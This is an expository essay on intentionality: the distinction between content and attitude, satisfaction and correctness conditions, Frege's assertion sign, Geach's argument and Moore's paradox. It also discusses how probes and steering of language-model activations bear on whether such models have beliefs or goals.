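# How states represent something as being the case, in minds and in machines

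## What it means for a state to be about something

A state represents something as being the case when the state would be mistaken if that thing were not so. A belief that a door is open is wrong if the door is shut, whereas a wish for the door to be open is not. Both states are about the same thing, and philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. The German philosopher Franz Brentano began the modern study of intentionality in 1874, and it continues in the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of language and cognitive science. The subject now also has practical importance, because researchers can read and alter the internal states of artificial neural networks and want to know whether any of those states resemble beliefs or goals.

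Four people are standing outside the same house. The first believes that the door is open and walks up to it without looking for her keys. The second thinks of the door as open to work out whether the cat could get out, without taking a view on whether the door really is open. The third wants the door open. The fourth orders it by calling "Open the door!" to someone inside. If the door is shut, only the first person has made a mistake. The third has an unsatisfied desire, and the fourth has given an order that no one has yet carried out.

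All four share one *content*, that the door is open. The content is what a state represents, and English usually expresses it in a that-clause. The first three people differ in *attitude*, the way a state holds its content. An order is an act of speech, and philosophers use the word *force* for speech where they would use "attitude" for a state of mind. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a sentence on paper, a pattern of activity in a brain or a list of numbers in a computer. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), are two vehicles with one content.

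Grammar shows the difference between content and force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have a common element, that the door is shut, which a speaker can ask about, command or assert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, Erik Stenius compared this element in 1967 with a chemical radical, a group of atoms that occurs in many compounds but does not normally exist alone. Several linguists and philosophers now hold, however, that a question expresses a set of propositions, its possible answers, and that an imperative expresses a property, which goes on the hearer's "to do list" if she accepts the order. If they are right, the content of "Shut the door!" is similar but not identical to the content of the belief that the door is shut. It is still clear what the world must be like for someone to have obeyed the order.

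Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of an inner "language of thought", held that a vehicle with some content is a belief because of the role it plays. On his view, a person believes that the door is open when an inner sentence with that content is ready for use in her inferences and plans. Philosophers say, figuratively, that the sentence is in her "belief box". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly says that someone who believes that it is raining tends to treat that content as true wherever it bears on her reasoning. Dispositionalists think that belief is just this tendency and doesn't require an inner sentence. They ask us to imagine an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he has beliefs before anyone has looked inside his head. If the dispositionalists are right, an investigator who fails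 to find a vehicle for a belief has not shown that the belief is missing.

### Thoughts about what does not exist

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at something, as a bow is aimed at a target. It has no special link with intentions, since a memory of a door and a fear that the door is open have intentionality just as an intention to open it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes it from logicians' "intensionality", with an *s*, which is a feature of words and sentences.

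Brentano claimed in 1874 that every mental phenomenon, and nothing else, contains something as its object. In judgement a person affirms or denies something, and in desire she desires something. In an appendix of 1911 he returned to a puzzle about this claim. An ordinary relation requires both its terms to exist. If one thing is larger than another, for example, both things exist. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. People admire Sherlock Holmes, and a woman on her way home may want the door open when, unknown to her, the house burned down an hour ago. Brentano therefore suggested that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational".

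Some states are about things that do not exist, which rules out the simplest physical account of aboutness, that a state is about whatever it is currently in contact with. A minority of philosophers conclude that there are objects that do not exist and that thoughts relate us to them, but most reject this. Another approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) associates with John Searle, starts from the ways a state can fail. People can have beliefs about Shangri-La because beliefs can be false, and can long to live there because longings can go unfulfilled. On this approach, a state has intentionality when it has conditions of satisfaction, meaning a way the world must be to match its content. Fiction is hard to fit into this approach, because the thought that Hamlet is a prince does not seem simply false.

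### Propositions, and the attitudes people take to them

A content that can be true or false is usually called a *proposition*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of Galileo, who presumably expressed his belief about the earth in Italian, as "La terra si muove". An English speaker who says that the earth moves believes the same thing he did. They share the proposition that the earth moves, which is true if the earth moves and false otherwise, whatever language it is expressed in. What they share can't be a sentence, because they use different ones, or an episode in anyone's head, because they lived centuries apart. A *propositional attitude* is a state of taking some stance towards a proposition, and reports of such states have the form "S A that P": Ahmed (S) hopes (A) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (P). The attitude can come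 in degrees. Someone whose *credence*, or degree of belief, in rain today is 0.25 thinks there is a one in four chance of rain.

Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Gottlob Frege placed them in a "third realm", neither mental nor physical. Bertrand Russell once agreed, but later dismissed them as "curious shadowy things". Two proposals dominate now. One identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so believing that the door is open means ruling out every world in which it is shut. This works well for beliefs like this one, but not for mathematical beliefs. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so anyone who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would also believe that the cosine of 0 is 1. The other proposal gives propositions a structure, with parts that correspond to concepts such as *door* and *open*. This avoids the problem but makes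 propositions harder to find in a brain or a computer, because a researcher must show both that the parts are there and that they are combined in the right way.

### A door, and that the door is open

Representing a door is different from representing that the door is open. A person can picture a door, or be afraid of it, without representing anything that could be true or false. Grzankowski argues in *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional* that attitudes to objects, such as his liking Sally or his brother's fear of snakes, are common and do not reduce to attitudes to propositions. Believing that something is so takes more than an object, because a believer can't be wrong about a door by itself, only about a *state of affairs*, such as the door's being open.

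David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an observer who finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in an AI system still does not know whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Representing a state of affairs does not require anything like a sentence. A map with the river drawn north of the mountain represents the river as being north of the mountain, and it is inaccurate if the river lies to the south.

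Brentano would have objected to the claim that only a state of affairs can be judged to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (2000) describes his view that a person who judges that there are red trees acknowledges an object, a red tree, rather than accepting a proposition. A person who judges that there are none rejects the same object. He argued that every statement of traditional logic could be rewritten to fit this theory. "All S are P", for example, becomes "An S that is not P does not exist." Few philosophers follow him today, and he later revised the theory. But even without propositions, he agreed with his opponents in distinguishing content from attitude. He wrote that the same object is before the mind whether someone affirms it, denies it or asks about it, and so the step from thinking of something to judging it adds nothing to what the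 person is thinking of.

### Active and stored states

Most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. Someone who believes plaid ties are hideous rarely thinks about it, but she still believes it when she isn't thinking about it. The belief is *occurrent* while it is active and *dispositional* the rest of the time. Desires work the same way. A man may want for months to propose to his partner but be conscious of the desire only now and then.

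Dispositional beliefs cannot all be stored individually, because anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The common explanation is that people believe *implicitly* whatever they can quickly derive from what they have stored. But quickness is a matter of degree, so this leaves no sharp line between what a person already believes and what she would only work out if asked. The line is similarly unclear for computers, which may produce a right answer by looking it up or by working it out on the spot.

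### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the vectors of that token and earlier ones, then adds it to a running total called the *residual stream*. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The door is", tokens such as "open" and "closed" might get high probabilities. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

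A language model computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The *weights* determine how each layer transforms its input. During training, the network predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model processes and generates text. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, and they differ from one input to the next.

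Chalmers suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes, if it has any, would be in its activations, and its dispositional ones in its weights. He describes experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) that provide some evidence for the claim about weights. They altered weights in a middle layer of GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", so that it answered "Rome". The edited network then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the change worked in only one direction. Given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the network did not name the Eiffel Tower, though a person who had really changed her mind would have. The mapping is also rough because activations can store information for the length of a text. A model that reads "The key is in the chest" at the start of a long story can use that information pages later without any change to its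 weights, because the activations for those early tokens remain available.

Later experiments rely on two techniques. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations. In the simplest case it takes an activation vector *x*, computes *w · x + b* and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe separates examples whose answers she already knows, such as activations from texts in which the door is open and from texts in which it is shut, and then tests it on new texts. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. In an *intervention*, or *steering*, the researcher changes the activations, often by adding a multiple of some vector, *x + αv*, and observes what the network does differently.

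Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to tell from its activations whether, for instance, there was a black tile on square e4. A probe alone shows only a correlation, though, and a network can carry information that it never uses. The researchers therefore altered the activations to correspond to a white tile on e4, and the network then chose moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers takes the two results together as a stronger case than the probes alone that the network represents the board.

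We can ask two questions about any internal state in a brain or a network. The first is whether the state has content or merely correlates with something that interests an observer. The second is whether a state that has content holds that content as being the case. The Othello experiment bears mainly on the first question. The second arises, for example, when a model reads "The door is open", then "Suppose the door is open", then "Open the door". Each time, a probe might detect an open door in the activations, and an intervention might change what the model writes next, but neither result would show whether the model takes the door to be open.

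Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents a war. The system may have registered that a war has broken out, or it may have the war as a goal. The first would be an *assertive* state, which represents its content as being the case and is mistaken if the content is false. The second would be a *directive* state, which represents its content as something to bring about, so a mismatch calls for a change in the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Chalmers thinks researchers can ask which of the two they have found without first deciding whether machines have minds. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and we can say so without crediting it with beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

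## How a state's content can be satisfied or fail

John Searle proposed in 1983 that intentional states are those with *conditions of satisfaction*. He used "satisfaction" broadly, for every kind of match between a state and the world. A belief is satisfied if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, an intention if the person carries it out, and a visual experience if things are as they look. In *The nature of Intentional states* (1983), the first chapter of his book *Intentionality*, he said that only some mental states have intentionality. Beliefs, fears, hopes and desires do, but some forms of nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety don't. Undirected anxiety isn't about anything in particular, so nothing could match it or fail to match it.

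A state's condition of satisfaction is different from the object the state is about. Searle (1990), in *Intentionality and its Place in Nature*, gives the example of Robert, who believes that Ronald Reagan is President. The object of the belief is Reagan, and its condition of satisfaction is the state of affairs that Reagan is President. A woman's belief that the key is in the box is about the key, and it is satisfied if the key is in the box. If the key is in her coat, the belief has an object but is not satisfied. If there never was a key, because the box has a combination lock, the belief has no object and is not satisfied.

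Charles Siewert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects satisfaction with two older ideas, directedness and content. He suggests that the possibility of error and disappointment allows thoughts to be directed at places that don't exist, such as Shangri-La. He also holds that two beliefs differ in content if one is true and the other false in the same context and at the same time. To state a belief's content is also to state much, and perhaps all, of what it takes for the belief to be true. But two beliefs can differ in content even when both are true. When George W. Bush was President, it was also true that the eldest son of Reagan's vice-president was President, but a person could believe one without believing the other.

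Intentions seem to break Siewert's rule. In an example from *Direction of Fit* (Kissine, 2007), a man wants his arm to go up and intends to raise it, but someone else lifts it with a rope and pulley. His desire is satisfied but his intention is not, although both seem to concern the same movement. Searle answered that the intention has a richer content, which also requires that the intention itself cause the movement.

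### Contents as sets of worlds

Philosophers and linguists often make this idea precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The formal theory doesn't depend on David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are universes as real as ours. Stalnaker (1976) argues in *Possible Worlds* that a way things might have been is more like a property than a place, and that it can exist even if nothing is that way.

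Let *W* be the set of all possible worlds and @ the actual one. A content *p* is a set of worlds, *p* ⊆ *W*, and it is satisfied if and only if @ ∈ *p*. Suppose the key can be in the box, the drawer or the coat, and the box can be locked or unlocked. If we ignore everything else, there are six possible worlds. The content "the key is in the box" is the set of two worlds in which the key is there. "The key is in the box and the box is locked" is the set containing only one of those two worlds, and it entails the first content because it is a subset of that content. "The key is not in the box" is the set of the other four worlds. If the key is actually in the drawer and the box is unlocked, the actual world is one of those four, so "the key is in the box" fails.

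Speaks (2023), in *Propositions as sets of possible worlds*, explains why this picture suits belief. One "belief set", the worlds compatible with all of a person's beliefs, describes everything she believes. When she searches the drawer and finds no key, she removes two of the six worlds from the set. This also accounts for beliefs that nobody has ever put into words. Bertrand Russell may never have thought about whether Big Ben was bigger than Gottlob Frege's earlobe, but he presumably believed it was, because Big Ben was bigger in every world in his belief set.

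Speaks shows that the theory's difficulty with mathematical truths, which hold in every world, also affects ordinary beliefs. "The key is in the box" is true in exactly the same worlds as "The key is in the box and there are infinitely many primes", so on this theory they have the same content. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes both parts. This leads to the absurd conclusion that a small child who believes that the key is in the box also believes that there are infinitely many primes.

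Stalnaker accepts that contents true in the same worlds are identical. He thinks this follows from the plausible view that beliefs and desires are dispositions that show up in rational behaviour, and he hopes to explain away the odd results. Part of his explanation is that someone who learns a necessary truth really learns something about words, for example that the sentence "Water is H₂O" expresses a truth. Speaks worries that this treats all ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of language.

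Contents about oneself raise another problem. Suppose a man with amnesia knows that Smith has the key and Jones doesn't, but has forgotten which of them he is. When he discovers that he is Smith, he learns something, but he may not rule out any world. Lewis concluded that contents are sets of *centred* worlds, worlds with a particular person and time marked. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, Stalnaker uses centred worlds to describe a person's state of belief but holds that the contents are sets of ordinary worlds.

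These disputes hardly affect a content such as "the key is in the box", but necessary truths complicate the idea that content requires the possibility of failure. The belief that 7 + 5 = 12 cannot be false, yet it clearly has content. So the requirement has to apply to a person's arithmetical beliefs in general, since she could have added wrongly and believed the answer was 13.

### The key in the box

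Ruth, Tom and Leila are looking at a closed, empty box. Ruth believes that the key is in the box. Tom supposes that it is, to work out whether they would have to break the lock. Leila wants it to be there. All three states have the same content, the set of possible worlds in which the key is in the box. The actual world is not in that set, so the content fails in all three cases.

Only Ruth is mistaken. Tom may even know that the box is empty, since people often suppose things they know to be false. A mathematician can begin a proof that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one. Leila will be disappointed when someone opens the box, but she is not mistaken. If the key had been in the box, the content of all three states would have been satisfied, but only Ruth would have been right about where the key was.

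A state that can be satisfied or fail has content, but this doesn't show what attitude the state involves, such as belief or desire. Even if an investigator knows that a state has the content "the key is in the box" and that the box is empty, she can't tell whether she has found an error, a hypothesis or an unfulfilled wish. Frege held that judging a thought to be true is a further step beyond grasping it, and nothing in the set of possible worlds where the thought is true corresponds to that step.

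Kissine compares wanting it to rain tomorrow with believing that it will. If tomorrow is dry, neither state is satisfied, because the world did not turn out as either required. Searle observed that a person can correct a false belief by changing it, but cannot fix an unfulfilled desire by calling it "mistaken". Kissine agrees that rational people behave this way but objects that this explains how the two states differ only by metaphor.

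### Why error must be possible

The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, because many trees grow one ring a year. But in a very dry year a tree may grow no ring. Suppose a 51-year-old tree has 50 rings. A forester who counts them and concludes that the tree is 50 years old is mistaken, but the rings are not. They resulted from how the tree grew, and the usual correlation has merely failed in this case.

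Nothing in the tree determines what its rings represent, so they can be wrong only by a standard that we bring in. Suppose a tree has lived 51 years but has 50 rings, because it grew none in a drought year. If the rings represent the tree's age, they are wrong. If they represent the number of good growing seasons, with which they also correlate, they are accurate. If 50 rings represent whatever conditions produce 50 rings, they can never be wrong, because those conditions include 51 years with one drought.

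Let *s* be a state and *C(s)* the set of worlds that satisfy it. *s* can misrepresent only if it can occur in a world outside *C(s)*. If we define *C(s)* as the set of worlds in which *s* occurs, *s* can never be false. A state with content therefore needs a satisfaction condition that does not simply follow from whatever causes the state, and theories of error in physical systems try to explain where that condition comes from.

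Whether a state represents something is a separate question from how reliable it is. A man who is wrong about the ages of trees nine times out of ten still has beliefs about their ages. Even if rings matched age perfectly in every tree on earth, that match alone would not make them about age.

Knowledge and perception seem to be exceptions, since nobody can know or see that the key is in the box if the box is empty. Mulligan (2007), in *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects*, argues that their intentionality is more fundamental than that of states that can be wrong. A common reply is that someone who knows where the key is also has a belief about it, and could have had the same belief if the box had been empty. Mulligan would not accept this as an account of knowledge, because he denies that knowledge is a kind of belief. If he is right, error is possible for beliefs and similar states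 but not for every state that has intentionality.

### Why similarity is not enough

Another view is that a state represents whatever it resembles. Anne Jaap Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that neuroscientists often use "representation" in a sense that goes back to Aristotle, in which to represent something is to copy or exemplify it. A paint sample represents the colour of a study wall in this sense, though it is hardly about the wall. In one line of research, scientists tabulate how much a brain's responses to various stimuli differ from one another, and compare the pattern with behaviour or a computer model. Jacobson objects that the similarity, however close, does not give the brain's responses a condition they can meet or fail to meet.

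Similarity comes in degrees, whereas a belief that the key is in the box is either true or false. A drawing of a box with a key inside resembles a box with a key in it, but it also closely resembles the same box when empty. The drawing alone doesn't determine whether it is an inaccurate picture of the empty box, an accurate picture of another box, or a plan for where to put the key. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about a picture of an old man climbing a steep path, which might look just the same if he were sliding down it.

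A commenter on Jacobson's post replied that similarity can provide conditions of accuracy, as long as the representation has a definite target and there is some measure of closeness to it. A toddler's blocky toy plane is a less accurate model of a particular aircraft than a hobbyist's kit, though either may be accurate enough for its owner. This seems right, but similarity alone does not give a yes-or-no condition, which requires a target, a choice of the respects in which the two things should be alike, and a threshold for how alike they must be. The conventions of mapmaking supply these when a map shows a river north of a mountain. The commenter did not claim that similarity supplies a threshold, and said that falsehood does not suddenly become truth at any degree of accuracy.

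### Zeus, love and spoiled milk

Thoughts about gods and fictional characters are still awkward for Searle's proposal. Siewert thinks it is problematic to call it simply false that Hamlet is a prince, or that Zeus and Poseidon are brothers. He also asks how we could state the conditions of satisfaction of such thoughts without appearing to refer to Zeus and Hamlet, who don't exist.

Nicholas Georgalis defends Searle on reference, arguing that a content determines what would count as its object, whether or not anything does. The explorer Ponce de León wanted to find the Fountain of Youth, and what he wanted is clear from what would have satisfied him. Thoughts about Zeus and thoughts about Pegasus both lack objects, but they differ because different things would have satisfied them. This account works well for Ponce de León but is less convincing for Hamlet. Saul Kripke argued that no possible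 person would have been a fictional character, however closely the person resembled the character. If he is right, no possible world satisfies the thought that Hamlet is a prince or the thought that Hamlet is a plumber, so if contents are sets of possible worlds, the two thoughts have the same content.

A popular solution is to read the thought that Hamlet is a prince as short for "In Shakespeare's play, Hamlet is a prince". This is true, and it would have been false if Shakespeare had written a different play. But the solution doesn't work for "Hamlet is a fictional character", which is true even though Hamlet is a real person in the play. Different thoughts about fiction may therefore need different treatments.

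Love and hatred are hard to describe in terms of satisfaction because they often have no that-clause. Searle's notation for a belief includes a proposition, as in *Bel* (the key is in the box), but the course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* give his notation for hating Harry as just *Hate* (Harry). Nothing would make hatred of Harry true or fulfilled. Searle tried to analyse emotions partly in terms of beliefs and desires that do have conditions of satisfaction, such as a belief that Harry is cruel and a desire that he suffer. Mulligan thinks emotions are a category of their own, and if they are, it is hard to see what would satisfy them. On that view, conditions of satisfaction are sufficient but not necessary for intentionality. A test based on satisfaction would still cover every state that represents something as being the case, since such a state must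 have a content that can be true or false.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue against the common assumption that someone who wants *p* has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where *p* is true. Suppose Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she has no inclination to drink it. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If Millie's desire were satisfied whenever she drank milk, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so drinking just any milk would not satisfy her desire.

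Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie wants to drink milk and also wants to drink *fresh* milk, so she isn't speaking loosely when she says she wants to drink milk. They compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if someone presses her, but Millie doesn't. They also consider the objection that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but has a stronger desire not to be sick, just as someone may long for a Porsche but not buy one for fear of bankruptcy. In reply, they describe Trina, who wants a tree planted by the end of the day to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees available are bonsais. Trina has no competing desire against having one planted, but she makes no effort to get one because it wouldn't hide anything.

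The argument depends on treating a person's dispositions as evidence of what would satisfy her. A critic could object that a bonsai satisfies Trina's desire without satisfying Trina. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that people also work for things that will never make them *feel* satisfied, such as having their names live on after they die.

If they are right, the words "the key is in the box" do not fully specify Leila's desire. If the key is in the box but has snapped in half, Ruth's belief is true, but Leila might not get what she wants. An empty box still leaves her desire unsatisfied, because the worlds that satisfy it are some of the worlds where the key is in the box. But when the key *is* in the box, a belief can be true while a desire reported in the same words is unsatisfied, so we cannot simply read a desire's satisfaction condition off its that-clause.

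### Satisfaction and correctness

Mulligan contrasts satisfaction with *correctness*, an idea he associates with the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A state is correct if it is the right state to have, given how things are. The table lists his conditions of correctness, applied to the key, beside the corresponding conditions of satisfaction.

| State | Satisfied if | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the key is in the box | the key is in the box | it is a fact that the key is in the box |
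| Conjecturing that the key is in the box | the key is in the box | it is probable that the key is in the box |
| Wishing that the key were in the box | the key is in the box | the key ought to be in the box |
| Admiring the locksmith | no condition | the locksmith is admirable |
| Preferring the box to the drawer | no condition | the box is better than the drawer |

Satisfaction and correctness coincide for belief but not for the other states. If the key is nearly always in the box, a conjecture that it is there today can be correct even though the box is empty. A thief's wish for the key may be satisfied without being correct. "Correct" is a normative word, like "ought" and "valuable", whereas "satisfied" means only that the content and the world match. Mulligan also argues that states do not generally represent their own conditions of correctness, since an animal could admire or fear something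 without having any concept of value.

The main advantage of correctness is that it covers emotions and preferences, which Mulligan thinks satisfaction cannot. But using it requires accepting that facts, values and obligations exist, which many philosophers doubt. Critics also say that correctness adds nothing in the case of belief, since a belief that the key is in the box is correct if and only if the key is in the box.

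Correctness does distinguish Ruth's belief from Leila's wish. When the box is empty, both are unsatisfied. Ruth's belief is also incorrect, but Leila's wish may well be correct if the key ought to be there. Tom's supposition is unsatisfied too, but the empty box doesn't make it incorrect to suppose that the key is inside. An investigator can't use correctness to discover which attitude she has found, because she has to know whether a state is a belief, a wish or a supposition before she knows which standard of correctness applies.

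## Asserting something and merely thinking it

Ruth believes that the key is in the box, while Tom only supposes it. Gottlob Frege gave the classic account of this difference. *The Thought* (1918) distinguishes grasping a thought, by which Frege meant a proposition, from judging it to be true and from asserting it. Ruth and Tom have both grasped the thought that the key is in the box, but only Ruth has judged it to be true. She asserts it when she tells someone that the key is there.

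Frege's main evidence came from questions. To understand or try to answer "Is the door open?", a person must grasp the thought that the door is open, but the person who asks has not yet accepted that thought. He believed that science usually advances in the same order. A scientist formulates a hypothesis, investigates it, and only then accepts or rejects it.

Frege built this distinction into his logical notation in 1879. A horizontal line in front of a formula, —*p*, merely presents the content *p* for consideration. Adding a vertical line, the *judgement stroke*, gives ⊢*p*, which records that the writer judges *p* to be true. His example was the claim that opposite magnetic poles attract each other. Without the stroke, the formula gives the reader only the idea of this attraction, perhaps so that she can draw consequences from it and test them. The stroke applies only to a whole formula.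 Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the stroke had no place in logic, because it shows only that the author holds the formula to be true.

Ordinary language has no equivalent of Frege's judgment stroke, a sign that marks a sentence as asserted. "It is true that the door is open" commits a speaker to no more than "The door is open", and an actor can say either line on stage without asserting anything. Donald Davidson later argued that no word or sign could guarantee that a speaker is making an assertion, because actors, jokers and storytellers would start using it at once. So an observer can't tell from the words alone whether someone has asserted them.

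### Geach's argument

Peter Geach gave the best-known argument for keeping force out of content in a paper of 1965. It concerns inferences like this one:

1. If the door is open, the cat is out.
2. The door is open.
3. Therefore, the cat is out.

Logicians call this pattern *modus ponens*. It is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. A person who asserts line 2 commits herself to the door's being open, but a person who asserts only line 1 does not, and may even be sure that the door is shut. Yet "the door is open" must mean the same in both lines. Otherwise the inference would resemble "If Ann is at the bank, her feet are wet; Ann is at the bank; therefore, her feet are wet", where "bank" means a riverside in the first premise and a financial institution in the second. So the meaning of "the door is open" cannot include the assertion, because the speaker asserts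 those words in line 2 but not in line 1.

We can state the requirement exactly using possible worlds. Let *W* be the set of all worlds, *p* the content of line 2, *p′* the content of "the door is open" inside line 1, and *q* the content that the cat is out. On the simplest reading of "if", line 1 excludes only the worlds that are in *p′* but not in *q*. The worlds that satisfy both premises are then *p* ∩ ((*W* \ *p′*) ∪ *q*). These worlds are all in *q*, whatever *q* is, only if *p* is a subset of *p′*. This means that "the door is open" cannot be true on its own but false after "if" in the same world. The natural explanation is that *p* and *p′* are the same set.

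Geach used the argument against philosophers who explained what a word means by the act a speaker performs with it. Some said, for example, that calling something good is commending it. But someone who says "If the wine is good, we'll buy a case" isn't commending the wine. The same problem arises with "or", "not" and reports of what other people think.

The argument shows that asserted and unasserted sentences can have the same content, but not that anyone can think of the door as open without taking a stance on whether it is. Frege believed that people can do this, but the philosopher Peter Hanks denies it.

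### Predication and commitment

Schiller's *Acts of Desire* describes the theory behind Hanks's view. Hanks and Scott Soames both identify propositions with types of act. To think that a parrot called Rodrigo is red is to refer to Rodrigo and predicate redness of him, and the proposition that Rodrigo is red is this type of act. The theory is attractive because it explains how thoughts get their contents. Thinkers represent Rodrigo as red themselves, so they don't have to make contact with abstract objects that already represent him that way.

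Hanks and Soames disagree about what predicating involves. Hanks compares it to sorting. Someone who puts Rodrigo with the red things has taken a position on his colour and can be wrong about it, so predication already commits her. Hanks writes the proposition as ⊢⟨Rodrigo, RED⟩, which moves Frege's judgement stroke into the content. Asking whether Rodrigo is red and ordering him to be red combine the same components in other ways, ?⟨Rodrigo, RED⟩ and !⟨Rodrigo, RED⟩. Soames thinks predication is neutral, so people predicate redness of Rodrigo whether they judge that he is red, imagine that he is red or wonder whether he is, just as people travel whether they walk, run or crawl.

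Schiller points out that Hanks's view resembles a psychological theory that goes back to Spinoza and that Eric Mandelbaum has recently defended. According to this theory, people cannot contemplate a proposition without first believing it. If so, Tom must have believed for a moment that the key was in the box, then withdrawn that belief in order to suppose that it was.

Hanks answers Geach by saying that "if" *cancels* the commitment. The speaker predicates openness of the door in both premises, so the premises share a content, but in line 1 her predication does not commit her to anything. It is hard to see what remains of a committal act once its commitment is gone. A comparable case is chess, where a player who touches a piece must move it unless she has first said "j'adoube" ("I adjust"). If she has, she touches the piece in the same way but need not move it. But touching a piece commits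 a player only because the rules of chess say so. If predication is similar, then commitment is added to it, which is close to Frege's and Soames's view. If predication instead commits people by its very nature, then the speaker does one thing in line 1 and another in line 2, and Geach's argument applies again.

Schiller's own objection concerns desire. He imagines lying in bed, too cold to sleep, noticing that the window is open, and getting up to close it. He wanted the window closed, but he judged that it was open, that he was cold and that the open window was the cause. Together with his discomfort, these judgements are enough to explain why he got up, and he need never have thought of the window *as closed*. A defender of Hanks or Soames might say that he thought of it this way unconsciously. Schiller replies that he would have had the same desire, and acted on it, even without the unconscious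 thought.

In another of his examples, Schiller is waiting for a bus on his way to lunch and imagining his friend's vegan crab cakes. We could say that he wants to eat vegan crab cakes for lunch, his friend to serve them, or to taste a crab cake of any sort. These contents are true in different worlds, and none seems to be the one correct description of his desire. He is unlikely to perform a separate act of predication for each. Schiller suggests that the desire gets its content indirectly, from a feeling such as hunger together with beliefs about what would satisfy it.

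The objection counts against Soames as much as against Hanks, because both say that content comes from a thinker combining an object with a property. Hanks also suggests that desiring might be a kind of mental order, in which case Schiller would be mentally ordering the window to be closed. This doesn't help, since such an order still combines the window with being closed. But the bedroom case seems less decisive than Schiller thinks. He stops pushing when the window is shut, so something in him must distinguish the result he wants from other results, and a defender of Hanks or Soames could call that predication. Still, he is right that merely combining "window" and "closed" in thought would not make anyone get up to close the window.

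### Illusions that persist

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that spread outwards. The line with the fins looks longer, even to a person who has measured both lines and knows they are equal.

A person looking at two equal lines may see one as longer than the other, even though she believes they are equal. Her visual experience is inaccurate because it presents the lines as unequal, but she is not mistaken, since she believes they are equal. She is not just supposing that the lines differ, because she could stop supposing it whenever she liked, and she has no wish for them to differ. So a state can present something as being the case while the person in that state rejects it. This is more than grasping a thought, in Frege's sense, but less than judging it to be true.

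Such an experience can't be an ordinary belief, as some philosophers have proposed, because someone who believed both that the lines were equal and that they were unequal would be irrational, and seeing the illusion isn't irrational. Some philosophers treat it instead as an inclination to believe, held in check by the person's other beliefs. That is more plausible, but a psychologist who has shown the figure to students for thirty years may have no inclination left, and the lines still look unequal to her. Hanks could say that her knowledge cancels the commitment. But the lines go on looking unequal, whereas when "if" cancels a commitment, nothing still presents the door as open.

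An assertive state therefore need not express the view of the whole person or system. An investigator who finds one in a brain or a network still has to determine whether the person or the network as a whole accepts its content.

### Moore's paradox

Frege's last step was from judging to asserting. J. L. Austin, who founded the modern theory of speech acts, at first distinguished utterances that report facts from utterances that *do* something, such as baptizing a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped the distinction partly because it was unclear why expressing a wish should count as doing something if stating a fact did not. A puzzle that G. E. Moore published in 1942 helps show what a person does when she states a fact.

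Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This is puzzling because the sentence could easily be true. It often rains when people have no idea that it is raining. The speaker can also say, without absurdity, that it is raining and Robin doesn't believe it, or that it rained yesterday and she herself didn't believe it then. She can even suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is raining now and she doesn't believe it.

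Since the content is consistent, the absurdity must come from asserting it. Moore argued that a person who asserts something implies that she believes or knows it. By asserting that it is raining, the speaker implies that she believes it, and then she denies that she does. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the absurdity disappears if someone reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, since she hasn't asserted that it is raining.

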